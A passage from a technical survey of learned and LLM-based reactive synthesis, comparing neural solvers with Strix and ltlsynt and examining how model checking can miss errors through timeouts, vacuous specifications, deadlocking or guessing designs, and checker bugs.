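The network's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many specifications it solves that Strix does not. The 2024 network solves 1.6 times as many competition specifications as the 2021 network, but it adds about fifteen times as many to Strix's total (31 compared with two). If unfamiliar input makes the network fail only on specifications that Strix can solve, the portfolio's total stays the same.

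### When it pays to try the network first

Someone with a single machine might run the network first and start the symbolic solver only if the network fails. If the network succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

t_network + (1 − p) × t_solver.

This expected time is less than the solver's time alone when the network's success rate p is greater than t_network / t_solver. NeuroSynt's network took 8.6 seconds on average, including model checking, and Strix took 33.4 seconds, so the break-even success rate is about 26%. At the network's actual rate of 34.8%, the expected time would be 30.4 seconds, a saving of three seconds. If specifications from a new source lowered the rate to 10%, the expected time would rise to 38.7 seconds. Even if the network always failed, it would add only 8.6 seconds on average, and its running time varies little between specifications (standard deviation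 3.3 seconds).

This calculation is only an illustration, because the two averages come from different hardware and different specifications. The network ran on a cluster with graphics processors (GPUs) and Strix on one with ordinary processors (CPUs). The Strix average must also leave out the 217 specifications that it failed to solve, since an hour for each of those would by itself bring the average above 700 seconds. Other timings from the same experiments give very different break-even points:

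| Comparison | Network | Strix | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different clusters, Strix's failures left out | 8.6 s | 33.4 s | 26% |
| Both on the GPU cluster, two-minute limit, failures left out | 8.6 s | 3.7 s | none |
| Both on the GPU cluster, failures counted as two minutes | 8.6 s | 29.9 s | 29% |
| Both on the CPU cluster, failures counted as one hour | 79.4 s | 753 s | 11% |

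The network solved about 40% of the specifications that Strix could solve within an hour and 14% of the rest, but the formula also assumes that the network is equally likely to succeed however long Strix takes. The network saves time overall exactly when the solver time it saves, averaged over all specifications, exceeds its own running time.

With a two-minute limit for Strix, the network would save roughly 5 to 7 seconds per specification, less than the 8.6 seconds it takes to run. With a one-hour limit, the 31 avoided timeouts alone save 31 hours, while running the network on the whole library takes less than three hours. Nearly all the benefit comes from specifications on which Strix would have timed out, so the network's success rate on those is the most important one to monitor when specifications come from a different source.

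Starting with the symbolic solver may be better. Strix solved 833 of the 1,075 specifications within two minutes on the GPU cluster, so a tool could run Strix for two minutes, try the network on the remaining 242, and then return to Strix. The order matters even more for reasoning models. GPT-5 took over twenty times as long as ltlsynt per solved specification, so trying GPT-5 first would usually waste time on specifications that ltlsynt can solve.

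### Repairing a faulty circuit

If the checker rejects every candidate, the tool can still use a rejected circuit as a starting point. Cosler, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to repair such circuits in *Iterative Circuit Repair Against Formal Specifications*. It takes a specification and a faulty circuit and writes a complete new circuit. The model checker tests the new circuit and, if it is also wrong, the network uses it as the input for another round. The network doesn't receive the checker's counterexample, so the only information it gets from the check is that the circuit is faulty.

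The training data included mistakes that a copy of the 2021 synthesis network made on its own dataset. It also included correct circuits that were deliberately damaged by deleting lines or changing the numbers that connect the wires. These damaged circuits make up 61% of the final dataset. A faulty circuit is sometimes closer to a different correct circuit than to the reference solution, so when a closer one was found, it replaced the reference.

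In one example, an arbiter for four clients took two rounds of repair. The synthesis network's circuit used the same signal to control two of the grants, so both could be on at once. The first repair still had two grants on one signal but added most of the logic for a counter. The second repair produced a correct arbiter that serves the clients in turn.

The table below gives the share of specifications solved, with up to five rounds of repair on the held-out and timed-out specifications and up to two on the others. The last column is the share of the synthesis network's failures that repair fixed.

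| Test set | No repair | One round | All rounds | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out specifications | 77.1% | 82.6% | 83.9% | 30% |
| SYNTCOMP, within size limits | 64.1% | 71.7% | 75.9% | 33% |
| Smart Home, within size limits | 42.9% | 61.9% | 66.7% | 42% |
| Specifications on which Strix timed out | 26.1% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 11% |

Repair added 6.8 percentage points on held-out specifications and 11.8 on the competition ones. The gain was larger away from the training distribution partly because there were more failures to fix. Repair fixed a similar share of failures in both cases (30% and 33%). The Smart Home figure is higher, but it comes from about five specifications.

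The number of failures can't be the whole explanation, because the timed-out specifications had the most failures and repair fixed only 11% of them. Cosler and colleagues found that repair success depended mainly on the number of edits between the faulty circuit and the target, and less on the size of the specification or the circuit. The synthesis network's faulty circuits may therefore be close to correct for many human-written specifications but far from correct for the timed-out ones. Researchers could test this by measuring the distance from each rejected circuit to the nearest known correct one.

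Some of the gain may also come from extra attempts, since each round of repair produces up to sixteen new candidates. Going from eight candidates to sixteen raised the 2021 network's score by 4.4 points on held-out specifications and 4.2 on small competition ones. One round of repair, which roughly doubles the number of candidates again, added 5.5 and 7.6 points. Extra attempts could therefore account for most of the held-out gain but only about half of the competition gain. Cosler and colleagues showed that a larger synthesis network did not produce a similar improvement, but that comparison doesn't control for the number of attempts.

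The remaining difference might be because candidates from one beam tend to share the same mistake when the specification is unfamiliar. A faulty circuit gives the repair network a new input, which could lead to more varied answers. Even when repair fails, it usually makes some progress. On the repair network's own test set, its output satisfied more of the individual guarantees in 76% of cases than the faulty input did, and fewer in 2%.

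A counterexample gives a solver more information than a bare rejection. GPT-5.5, which received counterexamples, fixed 39% of its failures on the competition library, compared with 33% for the repair network. The models and specifications differ too much for this comparison to show how much the counterexamples helped.

### Guiding the search inside a symbolic solver

A learned component can also be useful without writing circuits. A classical solver turns the formula into a game, which may be too large to build in full, but a winning strategy often needs only a small part of it. SemML uses a learned component to decide which parts to explore, and it solved two fewer specifications than ltlsynt in the 2025 competition.

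*SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool finds that part. Each state of the game is labelled with LTL formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied. If the label is ¬a ∨ G F (a ∧ X b), a player who controls a can win at once by setting it to false, whereas setting it to true creates an obligation that lasts forever. SemML's learned component, a set of decision trees, ranks the available moves using a few numerical features of these labels, such as a formula's size or how easy it is to satisfy.

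SemML then follows the highest-ranked moves for one player against every possible reply by the other. An exact algorithm checks whether that player already wins in the explored part, counting every unexplored state as a loss. A win under this assumption is also a win in the full game, so a poor ranking can't produce a wrong answer. If there is no winner yet, SemML explores more moves and checks again, and in the worst case it builds the entire game.

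Křetínský and colleagues trained the component on 1,000 synthetic formulas whose automata had at most 500 states. They tested the tool on synthetic formulas with more than 20,000 states and on the 2024 competition library. The speed comparisons cover specifications that both tools solved.

| | Synthetic | SYNTCOMP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by both SemML and Strix | 30 | 951 |
| Solved only by SemML | 53 | 49 |
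| Solved only by Strix | 0 | 27 |
| SemML's speed relative to Strix, if either took over 5 seconds | 8.6 times | 1.4 times |
| SemML's speed relative to Strix, if either took over 5 minutes | 13.4 times | 3.6 times |

SemML's advantage is much smaller on the competition specifications, but unfamiliar input is only one possible cause. A significant part of that smaller advantage comes from ordinary engineering improvements. Křetínský and colleagues also point out that many arbiters require a solver to explore nearly the whole game, which makes any guidance useless. The competition library is also partly familiar, since the synthetic formulas use patterns that Schmitt and colleagues extracted from an earlier edition.

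Guidance can reduce the number of problems solved, as shown by the 27 specifications that only Strix solved. Křetínský and colleagues suspect that on some of them SemML's guidance took a "bad turn" early on and the search never got far enough to correct it. Strix explores more broadly and has a better chance of finding the right part of the game. As a safeguard, SemML switches to the other player if it explores too many states for one player without completing a strategy. *SemML 2.0* adds a learned model that predicts which player to explore for first.

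### How far learned guidance carries over to larger problems

A study of Boolean satisfiability measures more directly how well guidance works on larger problems. Modern solvers for this task repeatedly pick a variable, assign it true or false, and work out which other values this forces. If this causes a contradiction, called a conflict, the solver adds a clause that rules out the mistake and backtracks. Good choices of variable and value lead to fewer conflicts.

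In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make a few of these choices. To create the training data, they paused a solver at selected points, tried up to sixteen choices from each, and recorded which led to less search. They trained separate networks on three families of problems with 40 to 200 variables, then tested them without further training on problems with 200 to 400 variables (at most 300 for the third family). The solver could call the network at most three times per problem.

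| Problem family | Fewer conflicts, familiar sizes | Fewer conflicts, larger problems | Median search effort, familiar sizes | Median search effort, larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems like NeuroSAT's | 38.0% | 28.2% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Problems that imitate industrial communities | 11.1% | 3.7% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Problems that imitate industrial popularity and similarity patterns | 33.2% | 3.9% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

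Search effort here is the number of values that the solver's choices forced, relative to the same solver without the network.

Measured by total conflicts, the same method kept most of its benefit on one family and lost most of it on the other two. But the total can mislead. In the last family, the median large problem still needed only about half the usual effort, the same saving as at familiar sizes. A few very hard problems must account for most of the total, and the network helped little on those. The method would therefore still benefit someone with many moderately hard problems, but would make little difference on the hardest ones.

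Reducing the search doesn't always save time. On the familiar sizes, consulting the network took about 40 to 60 milliseconds per problem, while the unaided solver often finished within milliseconds. Guidance saved time only on harder problems. Sun and colleagues trained another version on satisfiability competition problems from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 1,200 from 2023 to 2025. The guided solver solved 21 that the unaided one didn't, but failed on 16 that the unaided one solved. On the 752 that both solved, guidance cut the total time by 10%, including the time spent waiting for the network. Both solvers gave the same answer on all 752, as expected, because the network affects only the order of the search.

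A language model that can't solve synthesis problems alone can still help guide a search for solutions. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) uses a language model's next-token probabilities to steer a symbolic search for recursive functions. The search drops a partial program once a counterexample shows that no completion of it can be correct. The language model, Qwen2.5, solved none of the 32 problems alone, and the best search without a language model solved 22. The guided search solved 30. Egolf and Tripakis proved all 30 solutions correct, 13 of them manually. A model may therefore be much more useful as a guide than its success rate at writing whole solutions suggests, including on unfamiliar problems.

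### Choosing which solver to run

Different solvers succeed on different specifications, so a learned component could try to predict which one to run on each. In the *NeuroSynt* comparison by Cosler and colleagues, the best single configuration of Strix solved 858 specifications, while all the symbolic tools together solved 945. A perfect selector would solve all 945 with one run per specification.

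A selector can't produce a wrong circuit if all the solvers are sound, but a bad choice can use up the whole time limit. In the comparison of SemML with Strix, picking the better tool for each specification would have solved 1,027 specifications, always running SemML 1,000, and picking the worse tool each time 951. A selector that became unreliable on specifications from a new source could therefore solve fewer of them than always running SemML.

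A tool can limit the time lost to a learned selector's bad choices by alternating between two solvers in equal time slices. This takes at most about twice as long as the faster solver would alone, and the bound holds for any specification because the method involves no prediction. The tool could also alternate between the selector's choice and a fixed backup, which would take at most about twice as long as the backup alone.

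A more ambitious approach is to write a new solver for the problems at hand. Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, gave a language model sample problems from one source and had it write specialised solver code, which then runs without the model. They also derived when the initial effort pays off. Let F be the cost of producing the solver, Q the number of problems it will handle, and S the amount by which the best specialised solver would beat a general one on each problem. Specialisation pays if

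F/Q + ε < S,

where ε allows for having seen only a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. If producing the solver takes ten hours of computing and ε is small enough to ignore, a saving of 30 seconds per problem recovers the cost after 1,200 problems. The formula assumes that future problems come from the same source as the sample. If the source changes after 500 problems and the saving disappears, the effort was wasted.

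On one set of competition problems about graphs, the specialised solvers were 75 to 125 times faster than the competition's solvers, but their solutions were somewhat worse. Specialised code is also not correct by construction, so in circuit synthesis a model checker would have to check its output, as it does a network's.

### Networks trained for a single problem

Every network described so far learns from one set of problems and then has to handle others. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a new network for each problem. The task is checking rather than synthesis, and the aim is to prove that a given hardware design satisfies an LTL specification. The network serves as the proof, or certificate.

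The certificate assigns a number to each situation the design can be in. The number never rises, can't fall forever, and must fall whenever the run takes a step towards violating the specification, so a violation that needs infinitely many such steps is impossible. For the alternating arbiter, the number could be how many steps remain until a waiting client's turn. It falls at every step while the client waits, so no client can wait forever.

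Giacobbe and colleagues train the network on randomly generated runs of the design. A satisfiability solver then checks whether the certificate's conditions hold in every situation, not only the sampled ones. If they do, the design is correct; otherwise the certificate proves nothing, and the tool has to train again or use another method.

This network never has to generalise from one specification to another. It does have to generalise from the sampled runs to the rest of the same design, but the satisfiability solver checks whether it has. However, every new design requires its own training run, and some correct designs may have no certificate that a small network can express. The method also doesn't find circuits, though it could help check those that a learned solver proposes.

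## Errors that the checker does not catch

When a model checker accepts a design, it has proved only that every run of that design satisfies the given formula. It has not proved that the formula describes the device the engineer wants, or that the design works at sizes nobody checked. The proof is only as trustworthy as the checker and the programs that prepare its input. If the checker runs out of time, it produces no proof.

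### When the check does not finish

In the tests by Egolf and colleagues, nuXmv timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 circuits and 41 of GPT-5's 361 SMV designs, about 11% of each. They reran the checks on GPT-5's 41 designs for ten minutes each, and none finished. If those 41 were correct as often as the well-formed designs that nuXmv finished checking (85%), GPT-5's score would rise from 53% to about 61%. That estimate is probably too high, since a design that is hard to check is likely also hard to get right.

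*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* explains the limits of three kinds of model checking. The first stores sets of states as diagrams that are meant to be compact but often become enormous when the hardware does arithmetic. The second searches for violations only up to a fixed number of steps. The third, IC3, avoids that limit for safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, but does less well on liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens, such as a grant after every request.

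*Natural Synthesis* used nuXmv's IC3 routine and tested the guarantees one at a time to make each check easier. Timeouts were still a bottleneck, so the models wrote more correct designs than the scores show. The problem will probably grow as models attempt larger specifications. GPT-5.5's lead over the symbolic tools is widest on the largest members of each family, where checking also tends to take longest. A timeout also produces no counterexample to guide the model's repair.

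A user may be tempted to accept an unchecked circuit, and the competition has changed its own rule on such circuits. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (2016)* reports that the organisers could not model-check some of the solutions submitted in 2014, and that the number grew in 2015. The rules described in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015) (2016)* accepted only circuits that the model checker verified within an hour. By 2018 the organisers assumed that a circuit was correct if it was too large to check, though Jacobs and colleagues say that this happened only a handful of times. The assumption is reasonable for symbolic solvers, but it would have given GPT-5 another 41 solutions, some of them probably wrong.

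A partial check can also make an incorrect circuit look correct. Suppose an arbiter must issue a grant 16 steps after a certain request. A search that covers only the first 10 steps can't find a violation of that requirement.

### Designs that should work at every size

*Natural Synthesis* checked its parameterised designs only up to the largest value of n in the competition, so a design that passed could still fail for a larger n.

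Suppose, for example, that a model writes an arbiter that serves its clients in turn and stores the number of the current client in a five-bit register, which can distinguish 32 clients. If the tests use at most 27 clients, the design passes every check, but with 33 clients the last one never gets a turn.

The claim that such a design works for 40 clients is therefore an extrapolation, much like the claim that a network's accuracy on short formulas will hold on long ones. An engineer who needs 40 clients can set n to 40 and run the model checker again. If the check finishes, it shows whether the design works for that size. But the check usually gets slower as n grows, so it is most likely to time out at the large sizes where a new check is most needed.

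### When the formula is wrong

Few engineers can write temporal logic, so *Natural Synthesis* also tested whether a model can work from plain English. The test used a description written for each of the 57 families of specifications, with the parameter set to the largest competition value. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated each description into a formal specification, with up to three attempts to get the syntax right. The Spot library then compared the translation with the competition's own version. The figures are averages over three runs.

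| Result | Specifications (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Spot proved the two equivalent | 9.3 |
| Spot proved them different | 8.7 |
| Spot had not finished after 30 minutes | 26.3 |
| Gemini produced no valid specification | 12.7 |

Only about half of the translations that Spot finished checking were equivalent to the reference. A difference isn't always an error, because English is ambiguous and a translation may be stricter than the reference, in which case any circuit that meets the translation also meets the reference. Spot timed out on about 59% of the valid translations, so the true share of faithful ones could be much higher or lower. Researchers could narrow this range by repeating the comparison with two or three clients, since those checks should finish far more often and would probably expose most mistakes.

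Gemini then wrote a design for each translated specification. On average, 33.7 designs passed a check against the translation, but only 25.7 of those also passed a check against the reference. The other eight, or 24%, were proved to satisfy a formula that may not describe the intended device. Some of them may still be correct, since the check against the reference can time out. An engineer who has only the translation can't tell which designs these are.

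The opposite error also occurred. About four of the 30 designs that verified against the reference did not verify against the translation, so an engineer would have discarded working designs.

Gemini does not seem to follow the formula closely when it writes the design. *Natural Synthesis* gave Gemini the first version of each translation, including any syntax errors, because repairing the syntax sometimes changed the meaning. Several specifications with syntax errors still led to correct designs. When Gemini skipped the translation and wrote Verilog directly from the English, 31.7 designs verified against the reference, slightly more than with the translation.

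The direct route may also make misreadings easier to detect, because the design and the formula come from separate readings of the English. A misreading then goes unnoticed only if it affects both in the same way. However, the same model does both readings, and it may well misunderstand an ambiguous sentence the same way twice.

The translations would probably be worse for unfamiliar devices. The competition's formulas have been public for years, and the people who wrote the English descriptions worked from them. An engineer describing a new device has no such formula and is more likely to leave something out.

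### When the circuit exploits a loophole

A circuit can satisfy a formula in a way nobody wanted, even if every clause of the formula is intended. This usually happens because the formula has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", which is true whenever an assumption fails. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a circuit to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep that promise by injuring a player.

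Their first formal example has one request signal r and one grant signal g:

(G F r ∧ G (r → X (¬r W g))) → G (r → X g)

The operator W is a weaker form of "until". The formula ¬r W g means that r stays off until g comes on, or forever if g never does. The assumption is that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before a grant. Under that assumption, the system must grant each request at the next step.

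A circuit that never grants anything satisfies this formula. After the first request, the environment can't make another without breaking the second assumption, and it can't stop making requests without breaking the first. One assumption always fails, so the formula holds even if the guarantee is not met, which is called vacuous satisfaction. A circuit with g always on is just as small and does what the engineer wants, but nothing in the formula favours it.

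Some specification formats use a stricter rule, under which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the silent circuit above, which breaks its guarantee one step after the first request. But Bloem and colleagues show that the system can again withhold grants forever if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, because no finite wait violates that guarantee.

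The completion detector that *Natural Synthesis* prints as its main example seems to have a subtler loophole. The detector should announce that all clients have finished only when they have, but the condition that forbids an early first announcement is in a section that the format treats as an assumption. A detector could therefore announce completion at the first step. If any client has not finished by then, the assumption is false and the detector may do anything afterwards. If all have finished, the announcement is correct and the detector carries on normally. The model checker would accept this design, although it contradicts the English description. The printed Verilog design does not exploit the loophole, but a translation that made the condition a guarantee, as the English suggests, would count as different from the reference.

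One extra model-checking run can catch the crudest cases. The user checks the circuit against the formula "at least one assumption fails". If the circuit satisfies this formula, no environment can satisfy all the assumptions when interacting with it. This check flags the silent arbiter. It does not flag the early detector, because the clients can satisfy the assumption by all finishing at the first step.

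Other remedies work on the specification itself. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis (2014)* computes the positions from which the system can force a safety assumption to fail, so that an engineer can check for unexpected ones. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis (2015)* changes the goal so that the system tries to satisfy its guarantees even when it could win by making an assumption fail.

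Networks may learn to use such loopholes from their training data. The training example that Cosler and colleagues print contains assumptions that a circuit can cause to contradict each other, and a network that learns to do this could do the same with an engineer's specification that has a carelessly worded assumption.

### Designs that get stuck or guess

The language a design is written in can create further loopholes. An AIGER circuit always has exactly one next state for each state and input. SMV does not guarantee this, so Egolf and colleagues had to add checks when they let models write designs in it.

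A design deadlocks when it reaches a state with no successor. LTL formulas are about infinite runs, and a design that always deadlocks has none, so it trivially satisfies every formula. To detect deadlock, Egolf and colleagues ran nuXmv with an option that checks that every state has a successor.

They also checked that each design was deterministic. Consider the specification G (g ↔ X r), which requires the output g to be true exactly when a request r arrives at the next step. No circuit can do this. But an SMV design could choose g at random and then forbid any input that contradicts that choice. It would never get stuck, and all its remaining runs would satisfy the formula.

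To detect such guessing, Egolf and colleagues gave two copies of each design the same inputs and used the model checker to verify that their internal states always match. This confirmed all 50 of Qwen's solutions and 225 of GPT-5's 229. The check timed out on the other four, which they confirmed by hand. The prompt had also banned the SMV constructs that make such guessing easy, so these results don't show how often models would produce such designs without the ban.

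### Bugs in solvers and checkers

A program that implements a correct-by-construction algorithm can still have bugs. Perez (2019), one of the competition's organisers, told the developers of ltlsynt in June 2019 that a model checker had rejected its circuit for a prioritised arbiter. *Improvements to ltlsynt* (Renkin, Duret-Lutz and colleagues, 2022) traces the fault to a shortcut in the construction of the game. To save space, the program treated certain labels on the automaton as interchangeable, which was incorrect. The developers removed the shortcut in the next version.

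Another bug became known in January 2025. The release notes for Spot (2025), the library that includes ltlsynt, list a fix to the code that writes circuits in AIGER. In *bug report for ltlsynt*, a developer told Ye that the fault could occur with formulas that contain many terms of the form G (p1 → p2). Many hardware specifications contain many such terms. The developer could not reproduce the case Ye had reported, in which ltlsynt had supposedly classified a small unrealizable formula as realizable.

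Model checkers have bugs too. The remedy is to make the checker produce a certificate, a piece of evidence that a much simpler program can verify. If a property fails, the certificate is a run that violates it, which the simple program replays. If a safety property holds, the certificate can be an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For the alternating arbiter, the invariant could be "exactly one grant is on". It holds at the first step, flipping the bit preserves it, and it implies that the two grants never coincide. A satisfiability solver can confirm these three facts without exploring long runs.

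The hardware model checking competition made certificates compulsory in 2024. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that every participating checker produced invalid certificates when the organisers first tested it on random circuits. The developers fixed many of the bugs, but 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition were still invalid. A verdict can be correct even if its certificate is invalid, but eight of the 44 came with claimed violations in designs that other checkers had proved safe. In synthesis, such a false alarm would make the tool reject a correct circuit.

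Certificates add little enough running time for routine use. For the winning checker, validating them added 34% to the total running time, and it still beat the 2020 winner, which produced no certificates. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports 32 incorrect certificates among 1,825 in the tracks that use AIGER.

The 2025 competition did not require a certificate when a checker reported that a liveness property holds. This matters for synthesis because most arbiters guarantee liveness to their clients. NuXmv, the checker used in both language-model studies, gave 113 such verdicts without a certificate. In *Certifying rlive*, Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) have since generated liveness proofs with nuXmv for one algorithm and checked them in a theorem prover.

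A certificate also covers only the circuit given to the checker. In the exchange with Perez, a series of small programs turns the specification into a monitoring circuit and joins it to the candidate before the model checker starts. *Natural Synthesis* needs further programs to convert Verilog. If any of these programs changes the meaning of the specification or the design, the certificate can be valid for a problem other than the intended one.

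### What changes with a learned solver

A sceptic could object that none of these problems is specific to neural networks. Bloem and colleagues were writing about classical synthesis, and both of the ltlsynt bugs were in a classical tool. Engineers who write Verilog by hand also misread requirements, test their designs at only a few sizes and run into model-checking timeouts. The competition's labels can also be wrong. Under the 2015 rules, if the model checker accepted a circuit for a specification labelled unrealizable, the organisers assumed that the label was wrong.

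Errors caused by a faulty specification are not specific to learned solvers. A badly worded assumption is there before any solver runs, and a classical tool may exploit it just as readily as a learned one. A reasoning model that guesses the engineer's intention from the signal names might even do better, as Gemini did when it produced correct designs from broken formulas.

The reply is weaker for bugs and timeouts, because a wrong circuit from a symbolic solver such as ltlsynt reaches the user only if both the solver and the checker have failed. With a network, a wrong circuit gets through if the checker fails or the user skips the check.

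Unfamiliar specifications make this worse because the network submits more wrong candidates. Let p be the share of its candidates that are correct, and let f be the chance that the checking process accepts a wrong one. If it accepts all the correct ones, the share of accepted circuits that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose f is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration:

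| Candidates that are correct | Accepted circuits that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9.0% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, but an accepted circuit becomes ninety times more likely to be incorrect as the network's success rate falls from 50% to 1%. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the same proportion of accepted circuits is still incorrect.

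Real checking errors tend to occur on particular kinds of formula or design, not at random in this way. The risk is therefore higher than the table suggests for a solver that often produces those kinds, and absent for one that never does. Repair could add to the risk, because each counterexample steers the model towards a design that passes, whether or not it is the one the engineer wanted. However, an engineer can easily observe a falling acceptance rate and use it to decide when a certificate or a second, independent checker is worth the extra time.
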